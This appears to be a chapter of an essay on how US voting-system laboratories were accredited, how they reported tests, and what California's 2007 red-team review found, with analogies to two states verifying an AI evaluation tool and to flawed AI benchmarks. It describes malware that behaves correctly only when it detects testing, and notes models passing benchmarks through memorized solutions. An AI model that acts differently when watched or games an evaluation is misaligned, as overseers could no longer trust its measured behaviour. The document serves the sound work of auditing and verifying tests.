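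In July 2008 the EAC wrote to SysTest, concerned that the lab was inviting manufacturers to play an inappropriate part in developing test plans. The EAC cited an email in which SysTest seemed to rely too heavily on ES&S when planning the tests of an ES&S system, and to treat certification of the system as a goal, according to Route Fifty's *Lab certifying voting equipment failed to meet requirements*. This email is the closest thing in either case to direct evidence of the incentive Wagner and Norden described. SysTest denied any impropriety and said its goal was valid testing, whatever the result.

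NVLAP found further problems when it visited the laboratory. On 8 August it told SysTest that unqualified people had run some tests and that the laboratory had not properly documented or validated its methods. NVLAP, NIST and the EAC then sent people to watch the testing.

The EAC suspended SysTest's accreditation on 31 October 2008, four days before the presidential election. On 19 November it approved a plan to correct the problems, and on 5 March 2009 it lifted the suspension, according to the notices listed on the EAC's *EAC Accredited Test Laboratories* page. This was a real improvement on the CIBER case, because the supervisors caught the problems at a working laboratory and acted within months. It also showed that NVLAP's approval was a poor guide to how a laboratory would behave eighteen months later, when it was working for a paying customer.

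### Accreditation in 2026

A laboratory that wants to test voting systems today must first satisfy NVLAP, which examines its staff, equipment and procedures against an international standard for test laboratories. NIST then recommends the laboratory to the EAC, which invites it to apply. EAC staff check the laboratory's policies and circumstances, including its conflict-of-interest policy, insurance and finances, before the commissioners vote on its application. NVLAP reviews the laboratory after a year and every two years after that.

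The EAC does its own review of each laboratory every two years. Its staff read the laboratory's policies and watch some testing, but they give at least 15 days' notice, so the laboratory has time to fix problems before they arrive. Laboratories must report any change in key staff within 15 days. A change of this kind ended CIBER's application. Accreditation has no fixed end date, and only a vote of the commissioners can revoke it.

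The EAC's *Voting System Test Laboratories (VSTL)* (2025) page lists two accredited laboratories, Pro V&V in Huntsville and SLI Compliance near Denver. SLI is a division of Gaming Laboratories International. NVLAP's *Scope of Accreditation to ISO/IEC 17025:2017* (2025) accredits SLI through 2026 to test against every version of the federal standards since 2002.

Both laboratories have links to the cases of 2007 and 2008. SLI was formerly called SysTest. The EAC (2023) dates its original accreditation to 28 February 2007, when SysTest and iBeta were the only laboratories to receive one. (The EAC's *Certificate of Accreditation* (2025) for SLI gives the date as 24 February 2015, which seems to be a mistake.) Pro V&V's laboratory director is Jack Cobb, one of the two men who moved from CIBER to Wyle. These links are not evidence against either laboratory's current work, but they do show how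 few people in the United States test voting machines for a living. An authority that wants experienced testers has to find them in that small group.

The EAC can't easily threaten to suspend a laboratory when there are only two. When it suspended SysTest, other accredited laboratories could take on work, but suspending either laboratory today would leave only one. Replacing it could be slow, since the first five laboratories waited between 11 and 21 months from their application to NIST's recommendation. If a shortage of testing might disrupt a federal election, the EAC can grant emergency provisional accreditation without NIST. It did something similar in 2006, which led it to assess CIBER in a hurry.

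Manufacturers, however, can still move their business, because the rule against changing laboratories applies only within a single application. The EAC's mid-2026 *Voting Systems Under Test* list has eight systems. ES&S has sent versions 7.0 and 7.1 of its EVS system to Pro V&V and version 7.2 to SLI. It may simply have needed more capacity than one laboratory could offer, but a laboratory with eight or fewer systems to test would notice the loss of a customer that size.

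### Other ways to choose and pay

The most popular alternative in 2007 was H.R. 811, a bill in Congress that never became law. Manufacturers would have paid their fees into an account at the EAC, which would have assigned each system to a laboratory at random. A laboratory would have gained nothing by being lenient, since manufacturers could not have chosen to return to it.

Random assignment gives a careful laboratory no more work than a careless one. With two laboratories, each could expect about half the systems however well it worked. The EAC could instead send more work to the laboratory that found more real faults. That would reward good testing, but it would also make both laboratories anxious to please the EAC, which may be under pressure before an election to get systems approved.

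A public laboratory would not have to compete for vendors' business. Congress would probably have to change the law to create a federal one, since HAVA calls for "independent, non-federal laboratories". A state university might qualify. But politicians would set a public laboratory's budget, and the machines it tests would count the votes in those politicians' own elections. It would also have to hire voting-system experts from the same small pool as private laboratories.

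Opposing parties could also each choose a laboratory, so that every system had at least one examiner with a reason to be strict. This would roughly double the cost of testing. It may be unnecessary in a domestic election, because no party knows in advance whom most software faults would favor. The case for it is much stronger where each side knows which errors would help it, as A and B do.

### Who would test the tool for A and B?

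Suppose A hires the only laboratory that examines the AI evaluation tool. A gains from faults that lower its model's score, so the laboratory has a reason to overlook them. As an invented example, say a laboratory finds 80% of the faults that would hurt the state that pays it, but only 20% of the faults that would help. A's laboratory would then miss four out of five faults that lower the score, such as one that could turn 400 successes into 300.

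If B hires a second laboratory with the opposite bias, and both laboratories examine the whole tool independently, the chance that both miss a fault is 0.8 × 0.2, or 16%, whichever state the fault favours. Together they would find 84% of the faults.

That result depends on each laboratory examining everything. If they divided the tool, as CIBER and Wyle divided voting systems, a fault that helped A would have a 20% chance of being found in A's half and an 80% chance in B's. If faults were spread evenly, the average chance would be 50%, and it would be lower if some tests were never run because each laboratory left them to the other. The laboratories would also have to be independent in practice. If both used the same tests, or recruited from the same few specialists, they would tend to miss the same faults.

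Two laboratories can also disagree indefinitely. If A may not deploy a model until both approve the tool, B's laboratory can delay A's deployment by reporting trivial faults, but if A may deploy in the meantime, A's laboratory has a reason to delay approval. The states would need to agree in advance on who decides whether a reported fault is real. They could give that job to a third laboratory, which would try to reproduce the fault.

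They would also need a rule for sharing bad inspection results quickly. The EAC knew for months that CIBER's testing was unreliable while New York kept paying for it. If an inspector found the same problems at A's laboratory, B would want the report that day, because B might already be relying on that laboratory's approval.

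## Running the tests and reporting them so that others can repeat them

If A's laboratory tested the tool, B would have to decide how far to believe the laboratory's report. B could check the report by repeating some of the tests, if it described them in enough detail. The FEC's 2002 standards called for detailed reports on voting machines. But in 2007, California gave outside reviewers the laboratories' reports on systems it had already approved, and the reviewers often could not work out which tests the laboratories had run.

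### What a complete report had to contain

Hoke and Kettyle, who reviewed Diebold's documents for California, list four things that a laboratory's report needed under the 2002 standards:

- **Test plans.** The laboratory described each test and explained how the results led to its conclusions.
- **A requirements matrix.** This is a table of every requirement in the standards, showing whether the laboratory tested it and whether the system met it.
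- **A review of the technical data package.** The package holds the design, security and operating documents that the manufacturer must supply. The laboratory had to show what criteria it used to judge them.
- **A retest history.** Every new version needed fresh approval, so a normal report would show many rounds of correction and retesting.

The FEC's draft *Voting System Standards* (2001) also recommended appendices with the test data and the laboratory's analysis. The draft required laboratories to describe any fault the manufacturer had left uncorrected, but allowed them to recommend approval if the fault did not threaten to lose or corrupt votes. A state official who read only the recommendation could therefore buy a system without learning about its known faults.

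Hall and Quilter, who reviewed the Hart system, thought a good report should show a knowledgeable reader that the laboratory had run all the necessary tests, and should let a later tester repeat them exactly.

### CIBER's report on GEMS

CIBER's report on GEMS, Diebold's election management software, was 16 pages long. Most of it was general statements drawn from the standards. CIBER did not describe detailed tests or give their results, and Hoke and Kettyle could not tell what kind of testing it had done. They thought the whole report resembled the executive summary of one of Wyle's reports. CIBER later wrote 13 pages about a much smaller job, testing some of the report-printing scripts in a Diebold voting machine.

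CIBER may have run tests that it did not describe, but NASED relied mainly on the laboratories' reports when it approved systems. In 2006, Freeman, the EAC's assessor, had the same difficulty with CIBER's reports that the California reviewers had a year later.

Diebold's technical data package for GEMS should have prompted questions from CIBER. The part about protecting the operating system against tampering was a chapter copied, without attribution, from a 1995 Microsoft guide to Windows NT. It was a general survey of Windows NT's security features and included no information about which ones a GEMS computer used. Elsewhere in the package, Diebold described GEMS as designed for Windows XP, and the GEMS computer it supplied to the California reviewers ran Windows 2000 Server. Hoke and Kettyle could not confidently conclude that CIBER had assessed the documents against the standards at all.

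Diebold had also given CIBER much stricter security policies than those in its customers' manuals. A county that followed its manual could therefore run GEMS with weaker protection than Diebold had promised CIBER. Counties could not easily have noticed this, because the documents Diebold gave CIBER were confidential.

Wyle's report on Diebold's voting machines was much better. It described Wyle's methods, analysed the results and recorded the exact versions tested. Hoke and Kettyle considered this substantial evidence for Wyle's recommendation, but could not fully assess the work because they lacked some of the documents.

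Wyle also listed what it had not tested, while CIBER's report had no such list. Wyle's list included telecommunications, the combining of votes from several precincts, and the protection of vote data against improper entry during an election. These are serious omissions, but a state official who read the list could at least have asked who would test them.

### Boxes without reasons

Wyle's report on the Hart system was less helpful. It was marked "preliminary" and covered version 6.0, while California was using version 6.2.1. To cover the difference, Wyle had written a letter stating that later changes to the voting booth did not require new tests. It based this judgement on documents from two other companies but did not attach them. Wyle also wrote that the booth was not an active component of the voting unit, but the booth contained the electronic connection between the voting terminal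 and its printer. Researchers working on version 6.1 found that they could break this connection by moving the terminal.

The report had a 35-page appendix listing requirements from the 2002 standards, with boxes for "accepted", "rejected", "not applicable" and "not tested". Wyle gave no reasons for marking requirements "not applicable" or "not tested", and some of these choices are hard to understand.

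| Requirement | Box that Wyle ticked | What Hall and Quilter found |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for general-purpose operating systems bought from other companies | Not applicable | Hart's scanner ran on Microsoft Windows CE |
| Rules for data networks | Not applicable | The polling-place controller communicated with the voting terminals over a local network |
| Reading votes from one ballot at a time | Not applicable | Hart's scanner could take in a second ballot without scanning it |
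| Protection against malicious software | Not tested | No evidence that Wyle had tested any protective measure |

The standards required protection against viruses, worms and similar programs. Hall and Quilter suggested that Wyle may have left this out because it is hard to test. They have a point, but a laboratory can at least check whether a machine verifies new software before running it. Researchers had already demonstrated a virus that could spread between Diebold machines on memory cards.

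Wyle marked the box "not tested" without an explanation, so California didn't know what to do next. If Wyle had written "we have no method for this", the state would have known to find another tester, and if it had written "CIBER is testing this", the state could have looked in CIBER's report.

Even when a laboratory did run a test, readers might need to know how it had set up the machine. Percept, a company that tested the printer on Hart's voting terminal, found that an electrical surge could make the printer produce a false "ballot accepted" heading with a bar code. In its report, Wyle accepted this as harmless, reasoning that the counting software would notice a duplicate bar code and accept only one of the votes. But Hall and Quilter could not find any part of the terminal system that counted votes from bar codes. They also could not tell whether the testers had included serial numbers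 in the bar codes, a feature that California required counties to turn off. Without those numbers, the software might not have been able to recognise a duplicate.

### Tests that each laboratory left to the other

CIBER and Wyle each left some tests to the other. This was easy to do because Wyle tested the voting machines and CIBER tested the central software.

Freeman found that Wyle generally checked only the ports and cards through which data entered and left the machine, and did not run the central software. CIBER created sample elections and sometimes operated the voting machines to get results for its own tests, but it did not try many of the machines' functions because it expected Wyle to test them. In several reports, Wyle noted tests that CIBER was supposed to complete, but CIBER's reports lacked the detail to show whether it had.

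Wyle and CIBER could both fail to test a function, such as combining votes from several precincts. Wyle listed this among the things it had not tested in the Diebold machines. It would have been natural for CIBER to test it with GEMS, but nobody could confirm from CIBER's 16 pages that it had.

The two laboratories had once developed a shared requirements matrix, which should have prevented such gaps. Freeman found that the matrix omitted significant requirements, and the director of CIBER's voting laboratory told him that CIBER did not have that version. For at least a year before Freeman's visit, CIBER or reviewers working with it had also been reading the source code of voting machines, which had previously been Wyle's job.

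Using several laboratories is not always a problem. Hall and Quilter thought it less risky to give a specialist a small, well-defined job, such as Percept's electrical tests. CIBER and Wyle, by contrast, had divided the system at a point that votes had to cross, and neither was responsible for following a vote all the way through.

### The ballot that Hart's scanner did not read

Hart's eScan, a polling-place scanner for paper ballots, had a fault that an end-to-end test could have revealed. It arose in an ordinary situation:

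1. A voter feeds in a ballot with an error, such as too many marks in one race.
2. The scanner rejects the ballot but keeps its image in memory.
3. The voter decides to cast the ballot anyway, and a poll worker presses the override button.
4. The scanner can now accept two ballots in succession, and may take in the second without scanning it.

The second ballot might belong to someone who had filled it in correctly. That voter would see the scanner accept the ballot and have no reason to suspect that it had missed their votes.

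The standards required the scanner to read votes from one ballot at a time, but Wyle had marked this requirement "not applicable". The laboratories treated that whole part of the standards as CIBER's responsibility, but the fault was in a machine at the polling place. The national tests did not catch the fault, and consultants working for California found it in 2006.

The test needs no source code and could take a few minutes. A tester feeds in a ballot with an error, overrides the rejection, feeds in a normal ballot and compares the scanner's totals with the two paper ballots. But the tester has to know that poll workers use the override button and continue testing after the first ballot appears to have gone through. For this reason, Hall and Quilter argued that people with long election experience should test whole systems in realistic conditions.

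California's consultants explained faults better than the national laboratories did, but their tests were not easy to repeat either. They called their results "reliable and repeatable", yet their test plans listed the steps only by general titles, without the settings or data another tester would need.

Reports also did little good if nobody acted on them. Hall and Quilter called this the "leaky pipeline". Consultants omitted some of the problems they had logged from their reports, and some of their recommendations never reached California's official instructions for running the Hart system. Hall and Quilter proposed indexing every problem and noting whether someone had resolved it, judged it minor or made a recommendation, so that the next official could use the index as a checklist.

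### Publishing the plans and reports

Under NASED, the public could learn that a voting system had passed, but not how the laboratory had tested it. The public saw only a spreadsheet listing the parts of each approved system and its qualification number. *Sunlight on NASED ITA Reports* (Hall, 2009) says that everything else was secret because manufacturers claimed it was proprietary.

The EAC began to publish both test plans and test reports. In an early plan, from April 2007, for testing the WINvote voting system, the laboratory iBeta listed the items it had received from the manufacturer and the tests it intended to run, and promised to explain every "not applicable" or "not tested". Hall and Quilter considered this the best practice of the time.

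The EAC released a set of older reports by CIBER in response to a freedom-of-information request made on behalf of Susan Greenhalgh, an election researcher. A university research centre put them online in 2009, when officials had already been running elections on some of the systems for years. The reports covered 15 systems or components, nine from Diebold and five from Hart, and included the GEMS report that Hoke and Kettyle had criticised.

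Hall welcomed the new openness but had become less certain that the old procedures explained the old failures. He was not convinced that better people or a better process alone would have reduced the problems, because the technology and testing methods also needed to improve. Publishing a weak test gives people outside the laboratory a chance to notice its weakness, but does not make the test stronger.

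Publication also leaves a visible record of corrections. Hart's Verity Vanguard 1.0, the first system certified under VVSG 2.0, received its certificate in July 2025. The EAC has published revision 5.0 of SLI Compliance's *Hart InterCivic Verity Vanguard 1.0 Voting System Test Report* (2025), dated five months after the certificate. According to SLI Compliance's *Hart ECO 01743 Lab Analysis* (2026), the EAC found several incorrect references in the Vanguard test plan, the test report and Hart's own documents. SLI and Hart corrected them, and the EAC checked the corrections. The errors were small, but anyone repeating a test needs correct references to find the right documents.

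The EAC's *Approval of Hart Verity Vanguard 1.1 Test Plan* (2026) approves the tests proposed by the laboratory, SLI, on the condition that SLI performs them properly. It is therefore not evidence that the system will pass or that SLI will follow the plan. A reader has to compare the plan with the final report to find out.

### A laboratory report from 2023

Pro V&V's *Test Report Dominion Voting Systems Democracy Suite (D-Suite) System Version 5.17S* (2023) shows how much has improved since earlier reports, and what readers still can't check. It covers features Dominion added to a federally certified system for state approval, mainly ranked-choice voting and sending results by modem.

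Pro V&V recorded the software version of each main component and the models of the computers, modems and memory cards. Its list of Dominion's documents runs to about nine pages. It also described the two elections it had simulated, a general election with 19 contests in four precincts and a primary with 13 contests in two precincts. Another laboratory could assemble nearly the same equipment from this report, which was impossible with CIBER's report on GEMS.

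Repeating the tests would be much harder. Pro V&V did not publish the number of ballots it had scanned, the marks on them or the vote totals. It wrote that the actual results matched the expected ones and that the system had passed. Its description of the general election also contains a slip. It divides the 19 contests into groups of 5 and 15, which add up to 20, and readers have no data with which to resolve the discrepancy.

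Dominion hosted the modem tests at its own site while Pro V&V watched by teleconference. This suggests that Dominion's staff operated the equipment, though Pro V&V does not name the operators. Pro V&V calls its review of the changed documents "cursory" in one place but elsewhere describes checking that they met every requirement. It also based its conclusion partly on earlier tests of the same product, which it reused "where applicable" without listing them.

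Some of this is reasonable, because Pro V&V was testing modifications and directed readers to its longer report on the original system. It may also have the missing data in its files. But readers still have to trust Pro V&V's comparison of two sets of numbers that it could have printed.

### Errors in published AI tests

A widely used AI benchmark can contain many errors long after its publication. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming tasks taken from real software projects. The model reads a description of a problem and changes the code, and automated tests check whether the change works. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of these tasks. At least 59.4% of them (about 82) had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions.

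The 138 tasks OpenAI audited were ones that models often failed, not a random sample. Choosing them this way was sensible for finding tests that reject good work, but it can't reliably show how common such tests are. If the other 362 tasks were all sound, about 16% of the full set would be flawed. The audit can't show how much higher the true share is.

SWE-bench Pro is a harder set of the same kind. In July 2026 OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 tasks were flawed. Because this estimate covers the whole set, a user can learn more about the overall score from it than from the 59.4%.

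FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, also needed extensive repairs. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (June 2026) presents a corrected version of the hardest part, which shrank from 50 problems to 43. The wider update dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. This percentage, too, covers the whole collection, so SWE-bench Verified's 59.4% does not show that it is the worst of the three.

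Flaws on this scale could decide whether A may deploy its model. If 30% of the tasks in the agreed set rejected every correct answer, and A's model did equally well on sound and flawed tasks, a recorded score of 300 would mean that the model had succeeded about 429 times, which is over the limit of 400. A could then get permission it should not have, even if the tool ran exactly as its programmers intended.

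The effect would also vary between models. OpenAI found that leading models had been trained on some of the SWE-bench Verified problems. If a test rejects every correct solution except the original programmer's, a model that has memorized that solution can pass, while a model that works out a different correct solution fails.

A laboratory could discover a problem this large by checking only a few tasks. If 30% of the tasks were flawed, a random sample of ten would include at least one flawed task about 97% of the time. Measuring the extent of the problem would take a much bigger sample. The laboratory would also need experts who could recognise a flaw, and they may be hard to find for research-level mathematics.

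### A test report for A and B

The proposed outline below is for a report on the tool that A and B would share. It keeps the four parts of a complete report under the 2002 standards and adds the details whose omission later caused trouble.

| Part of the report | What the laboratory would include |
|---|---|
| Versions | A hash of every file in the tool, and the exact version and settings of any model used in testing |
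| Test plan | The steps and expected result of each test, fixed before testing began, with a reason for every later change |
| Requirements matrix | The result for each requirement and the record that supports it. Every "not applicable" or "not tested" has a reason and, if someone else is to run the test, that laboratory's name |
| End-to-end tests | Attempts followed from the task file to the final total, including interrupted runs, rejected answers and restarts |
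| Test conditions | The time, tools and memory allowed, the computers used, and who operated them and where |
| Check of the tasks | How the laboratory chose the tasks it examined, how many it examined and every flaw it found |
| Document review | The documents the laboratory read, their versions and the criteria it applied |
| Results | A full record of every attempt, with its individual score |
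| Faults and retests | Every fault found, including corrected ones, and the version in which the developer corrected it |

The laboratory should examine two groups of tasks and report them separately. The first, a random sample, would let it estimate the share of flawed tasks. The second, tasks that models nearly always fail, would be a better place to look for tests that reject correct answers. A would also want the laboratory to look for tests that accept wrong answers, since these could push its model over the limit.

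B could use the same kind of record to check A's 300 successes, for example by running the scorer again on the saved attempts. If the scorer applies fixed rules to the same files, it should report 300 again, and any other number would need an explanation. If the scorer were a language model, its judgements might vary, so the states would have to agree in advance on how much variation to accept.

B could also run 1,000 new attempts if A allowed it to use the model. The new total would probably not be exactly 300, because a model can succeed at a task once and fail it the next time. If the true success rate were 30% and the attempts were independent, the totals from two honestly reported sets of 1,000 would differ by 40 or fewer successes about 95% of the time. So a new total of 325 would be unremarkable, but 400 would be strong evidence that something had changed.

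The states could not publish all of this the way the EAC publishes its reports, because developers could then train their models on the tasks, deliberately or by accident. The records of A's attempts might also reveal abilities that A wanted to keep secret. But voting-machine manufacturers similarly claimed confidentiality for years, which kept some very poor reports hidden, so B would have reason to be suspicious if A alone decided what to withhold.

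One compromise would be to give the full report to both states' laboratories and publish a version without the tasks and attempts. The public version could include a hash of the withheld files, so that anyone who later obtained them could check that nobody had changed them. Until then, the public would have to rely on the two laboratories' account of what the files contained.

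## Attacking certified systems in California's 2007 review

A buyer can learn from a laboratory's report, at best, what the laboratory tested. In 2007 California gave three approved voting systems to university researchers and asked them to break in, to find out what the laboratories had missed.

Debra Bowen, the Secretary of State who ordered the review, had a political interest in the result. Harmon (2007), in *E-voting machine vendors, election officials slam review*, reported that she won the office the previous autumn after attacking her predecessor for approving one Diebold and one Sequoia system. But she hired the University of California to conduct the review, and her office published the researchers' reports.

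### How the teams worked

The California Secretary of State lists four kinds of team for the review. Source code reviewers read the programs. Red teams tried to defeat working systems as an attacker would. Document reviewers, including Hoke, Kettyle, Hall and Quilter, read the manuals and the laboratories' reports. An accessibility team checked whether the machines could be used by people with disabilities and people who needed a language other than English.

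David Wagner, who had read Diebold's interpreter for the state a year earlier, ran the code and document reviews. Matt Bishop of the University of California, Davis, ran the red teams and the accessibility review. Blaze, who led the team that read Sequoia's code, counted 42 researchers in all (*California voting systems code review now released*, 2007).

Besides the Diebold and Hart systems, the teams examined one from Sequoia Voting Systems. It had a touchscreen machine called the Edge, a ballot scanner, and central software called WinEDS, with cartridges to carry data between them. Researchers at the University of California, Santa Barbara (UCSB) attacked the Sequoia system. According to UCSB, 43 of California's 58 counties, with 9 million of the state's 15.7 million registered voters, used one of the three systems.

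The schedule was tight because state law gave Bowen until 3 August, six months before the presidential primary, to decide whether to keep the systems. The Sequoia code team started on 31 May and delivered its report on 20 July. The team attacking the same system had from 12 June to 10 July.

*Security Evaluation of the Sequoia Voting System*, by Vigna, Kemmerer and colleagues, quotes the rules for the attack. The red teams had to consider both insiders, who had access to the whole system, and outsiders such as voters and poll workers, who had access to only some of it. They also had to assume that attackers knew everything about the system, including its source code. Bishop (2007) explained in *Overview of Red Team Reports* that the teams made no allowance for locks, guards or other precautions a county might add, so they were testing whether the machines' own defenses would hold if all outside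 precautions failed.

### Eight people and 800,000 lines of code

Sequoia's code was the longest of the three, at over 800,000 lines. The eight reviewers received it on 7 June, a week after they started, so they had about six weeks to read it (Blaze, Cordero and colleagues, *Source Code Review of the Sequoia Voting System*, 2007).

They estimated that a trained engineer can inspect about 100 lines an hour in ideal conditions, so one complete reading would take 8,000 hours. Eight people reading 40 hours a week would have covered 192,000 lines in six weeks, less than a quarter of the code. The team itself estimated that reading all of it would take more than a year.

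The reviewers chose the parts of the code that mattered most for security, rather than reading all of it line by line, and looked for evidence for or against the claim that nobody could tamper with the system. Once they had found several related flaws in one place, they moved on, since an attacker with three ways in is about as dangerous as one with thirty. This is a quick way to show that a system is insecure, but it gives no assurance about the code they did not read.

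Blaze and colleagues were frank about what else they had not done:

- They were particularly unlikely to find a "back door", a weakness that a dishonest programmer had put in and disguised.
- They could not compile the whole system themselves, so they did not check that the source code matched the programs running in the machines.
- They had no voting machines in Berkeley. Those were in Sacramento, mainly for the red teams.
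- They did not look at how any county had installed or configured the system.

The reviewers also thought that finding half of all the problems in a manual review would be very good by industry standards. Their list of flaws is therefore a minimum, and fixing everything on it would not have made the system secure.

### What the teams found

The flaws were "surprisingly similar" across the three systems, according to Bishop and Wagner (2007), in *Risks of e-voting*. Most came from elementary mistakes.

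**Removable media.** Sequoia's polling-place machines stored votes on cartridges and memory packs, which poll workers took back to the county office. Blaze and colleagues found that a poll worker could change the votes on the way. WinEDS also did not seem to check whether the votes on a scanner's memory pack were consistent with the number of people who had voted, which a clerk could do by hand. Diebold's code for reading memory cards had buffer overruns, the same kind of flaw Wagner's group had found in the company's interpreter in 2006.

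Hart's machines communicated over networks as well as by memory card. Inguva, Rescorla and colleagues (2007) found in *Source Code Review of the Hart InterCivic Voting System* that each part of the system mostly trusted anything that looked like another part. A voter could connect to an unprotected link in the polling place, and a poll worker could use a management connection to replace a machine's software. Hart's programmers had designed these connections deliberately, without considering who else might use them.

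**Shared keys.** Cryptography can protect votes in transit only while the key stays secret. Sequoia had written nearly all its keys permanently into the software, and they were apparently the same in every jurisdiction, so anyone who got hold of a Sequoia machine in another state could extract the keys that protected elections in California. Vigna and colleagues pointed out that Sequoia could not replace the key that protected votes without changing the machine's software and having it recertified. Hart used one key for a whole county and stored it insecurely in polling-place machines, so an attacker could get the county's key by breaking into a single machine.

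Password security was also poor. According to Wagner's *Report on the California top-to-bottom review*, Sequoia's own encryption method for passwords was to add the same few letters to the end of each one. One of Diebold's passwords was the company's name.

WinEDS's menus restricted what each employee could do, but the software also gave every user an account with administrator's powers on the underlying database, where the county kept its votes. The red team got past the seals that Sequoia's representatives had put on the Edge, and reached sensitive parts of other machines by removing a few screws. The team also found no way to determine which version of the software an Edge was running. This undermines certification, because a certificate covers only one version.

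Malicious code could travel between the county office and the polling places along with the ballot layouts and the votes. On Diebold's system, it could pass from one memory card to the county's computers on election night, and from there to every machine in the county before the next election. On Hart's, it could spread through the county computer that officials used to check the machines. Inguva and colleagues tested parts of the attack on Hart's system but didn't have time to try the whole sequence. Blaze and colleagues thought malicious code could also spread this way on Sequoia's system under some configurations.

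If code can spread in this way, an attacker could change many votes without tampering with many machines. The Diebold code team thought that one skilled person with temporary access to a single machine might be enough, in a passage quoted in Techdirt's *Even More Trouble For E-Voting Firms* (2007).

The teams also found problems outside these four groups. Diebold's touchscreen saved votes in the order people cast them, with timestamps, and officials could work out the order on Hart's machines. Anyone who also knew the order in which people had voted could tell how each person voted.

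Like Diebold's system, the Edge contained an interpreter, which the 2002 standards banned. One of the interpreter's commands could change a counter that Sequoia's representatives had described as tamper-proof.

Vigna and colleagues also wrote malicious software for the Edge that could detect whether officials were testing the machine, so it could count correctly during the logic and accuracy test and then miscount during the election. Sequoia Voting Systems (2007) replied that this was true of any system with a test mode, and that California already guarded against it with parallel testing, in which officials run a mock election on real machines. This reply is fair only if the software cannot distinguish the mock election from the real one.

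These flaws were all in machines and programs. The teams did not investigate past elections and reported no evidence that anyone had used the flaws to alter one.

### The same flaws in other studies

California's review was the broadest in a series of studies. In the earliest well-known academic study, computer scientists at Johns Hopkins and Rice universities analysed the source code of a Diebold touchscreen machine in 2003 and presented their work at a conference in 2004. They had no machine and no help from Diebold, and worked from code that someone had found on a public internet site.

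Three years later, in *Security Analysis of the Diebold AccuVote-TS Voting Machine*, Feldman, Halderman and Felten (2006) answered an obvious objection to that work, that flaws on paper might not matter on a real machine. They got a machine from a private owner and reported that an attacker with access to it or its memory card for as little as one minute could install malicious code.

Ohio's review followed California's by a few months. Brunner, Ohio's Secretary of State, published the findings in *Project EVEREST* (2007) on 14 December. According to a statement that Hall posted, three teams had studied machines and code from Hart, Diebold (by then renamed Premier) and ES&S between September and 7 December.

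| Study | What the researchers had | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| Johns Hopkins, 2003–04 | Diebold source code from the internet, but no machine | Security flaws in the code itself, including a fixed key |
| Princeton, 2006 | One Diebold touchscreen machine | Attacks on a real machine |
| California, summer 2007 | Code, machines and documents for three systems | The counties' central software, and a comparison of three manufacturers |
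| Ohio, December 2007 | Code and machines for three systems | ES&S, whose system also had numerous flaws that the certification authorities had missed |

Several flaws recurred. The Johns Hopkins group criticised Diebold's fixed key in 2003, and in 2006 Wagner's group found touchscreens still supplied with a published default key. Hursti in 2005, the Princeton group in 2006 and California's teams in 2007 all got into Diebold's machines through the memory card. Florida commissioned its own study in May 2007, *Software Review and Security Analysis of the Diebold Voting Machine Software* (Gardner, Yasinsac and colleagues, 2007). It describes a memory-card attack that still worked on Diebold's scanner despite new defences that seemed designed to stop such attacks, according to a passage that a reader copied onto Schneier's page *More on the California Voting Machine Review*.

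These studies are not completely independent, because the field was small. Feldman and Halderman joined California's Diebold team. Dan Wallach, one of the researchers behind the 2003 analysis, was on the Hart team, and Bishop helped with Florida's review. People who have broken one voting machine may be inclined to expect the next to be insecure. But their attacks either worked or did not, and the manufacturers mostly disputed whether the attacks were possible in an election rather than whether they had worked in the laboratory.

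In 2006, consultants from Pacific Design Engineering had examined Sequoia's system for Alameda County and reached the opposite conclusion. They noticed the constant keys and unencrypted passwords but still called the system "inherently secure", expecting the county's precautions to deal with these weaknesses. They were also reassured by the Edge's unusual operating system, since attackers could not get a copy to study. Less than a year later, Vigna and colleagues found that this operating system made their attack easier because its simple use of memory was predictable.

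### Was the attack realistic?

Manufacturers and county officials said that the researchers had made their job far too easy. Stephen Weir, the president of the county clerks' association, compared it to "giving a burglar the keys to your house". Millican (2007) collected this and similar remarks from newspapers in *Numerous media outlets publish misleading attacks on decision to limit electronic voting* to argue that reporters had left out the researchers' side. The critics had three complaints, some better than others.

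They complained that the red teams had source code and manuals that a real attacker would lack. But Diebold's code had already leaked once, and Bishop pointed out that people had sold voting machines on eBay. In the same document where it attacked the review, Sequoia agreed that the testers needed to know the system to imitate a patient or well-funded attacker.

They also complained that the researchers had free access to the machines for weeks, but an attacker could buy a machine and study it for years. The researchers complained that they had too little time and access. Schneier quotes Bishop as saying that some documents did not arrive until 13 July, too late for the red teams to use, and that some useful software never arrived. According to Freedom to Tinker, a technology blog, the team attacking the Diebold and Hart systems believed it was close to finding several more problems when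 it had to stop and write its reports. Bowen called the short schedule her greatest regret.

The manufacturers had faced no penalty for delivering documents late. Schneier worried that if a company could avoid embarrassment by stalling until the deadline, the state might one day announce that the company's system had survived a rigorous attack.

The complaint about missing safeguards is much stronger. Sequoia compared the test to a bank robbery in which somebody had already removed the front door, the guard, the tellers and the alarm. It wanted a "blue team" to defend the equipment with the usual seals, cameras, logs and pre-election tests. The researchers partly agreed. Blaze and colleagues wrote that the practical danger depended heavily on each county's precautions, which they had not examined. Bishop said California had at least 58 different sets of procedures and there was no time to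 study them. The review therefore does not show how likely an attack was in any given county.

Even so, the safeguards were weaker than the manufacturers suggested. Sequoia insisted that nobody could remove its seals without leaving a trace, but the red team had easily got past seals that Sequoia's own representatives had applied. Blaze and colleagues wrote that many of the physical protections and procedures used with Sequoia's system seemed to rest on the assumption that the software was considerably more secure than it was. Such protections may be adequate as a second line of defence but not as the only one. Rubin (2007), in *Debunking the "laboratory" defense*, thought the argument about laboratories missed the point altogether because the red teams had found well-known weaknesses that a competent designer could have avoided.

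Sequoia's suggestion of a defended mock county was a good one, but it would have tested that county's precautions, and the other 57 counties would have learned less from it. NASED and California had approved the product, so the right question for judging their approval was whether the product could protect itself without those precautions.

### Why had certification missed the flaws?

Bishop and Wagner wrote that federal testing had "repeatedly failed" to detect flaws in voting systems. Blaze could not explain how any of the three systems had passed. The laboratories may have done their work badly, or perhaps no laboratory test can establish that a system is secure.

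Some features did not do what they were supposed to do, which is good evidence of bad work. Several of Sequoia's cryptographic routines took a key as input but did not use it, and anyone who had compared their output with a published example would have noticed. A device for activating voters' cards was supposed to lock after two wrong PINs, but because of a programming error it only stopped beeping. Sequoia's documents also described stronger encryption for early votes than the code contained. Blaze and colleagues thought that a single test of each feature would have caught these faults. Testers would not have needed to think like attackers.

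They had not studied the laboratories' reports exhaustively, though, so they could not say whether the laboratories had missed these faults or had noticed and accepted them.

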